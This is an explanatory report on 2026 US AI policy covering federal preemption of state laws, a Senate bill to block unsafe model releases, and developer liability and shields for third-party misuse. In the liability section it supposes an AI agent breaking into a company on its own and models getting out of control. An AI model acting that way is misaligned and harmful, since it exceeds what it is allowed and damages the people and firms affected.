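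DLA Piper notes that the draft would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, which covers what a developer does before deployment. States could still regulate deployers. This division is a problem for open-weight models, because almost everything a developer can do about misuse happens before release. A smaller developer could have no specific safety duty under state or federal law, because the federal duties apply only to large developers.

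Senate negotiators were working on another version in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a release. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

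### Lawsuits instead of rules, and shields for developers

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the creators of AI should be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump has rejected new safeguards but thinks the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On 9 October, his new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences.

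AI executives have also signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". A company does not owe victims anything for breaking a moral promise, so the policy depends on what courts can do under existing law. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that the law is unsettled on whether AI companies have to secure their models against contributing to harm, and on whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still identified essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for developers.

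The administration's earlier position on misuse was almost the opposite of Bessent's. According to The Fulcrum's summary, the White House's March 2026 framework held that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The framework also advised Congress to avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if Bessent meant only the harm that a model causes without a criminal's help. A developer would then be liable if its agent broke into a company on its own, but not if a thief used the agent to do it.

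Under such a shield, a developer that left out a cheap and effective filter would lose nothing when a criminal exploited the gap. The criminal would be liable, but victims often cannot find the criminal, or the criminal cannot pay. The victim would then bear the loss unless the law made a deployer responsible.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act offers narrower protection. It would protect developers from many civil lawsuits if they met certain disclosure requirements, according to NBC News Clone, a site that adapts NBC's stories. The bill is aimed at professionals such as doctors and lawyers who rely on AI in their work, and it mainly concerns errors. A doctor can often check a model's answer before acting on it, but the victim of a deepfake has no chance to check the model's output before someone uses it.

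There is a reasonable case for shielding developers from some misuse claims, because a developer cannot recognise every phishing email and might withdraw a useful product if it had to pay for all of them. The case is much weaker when the developer could have prevented the crime with one inexpensive filter. Congress could protect only developers that had taken reasonable precautions, but courts would then have to decide which precautions were reasonable.
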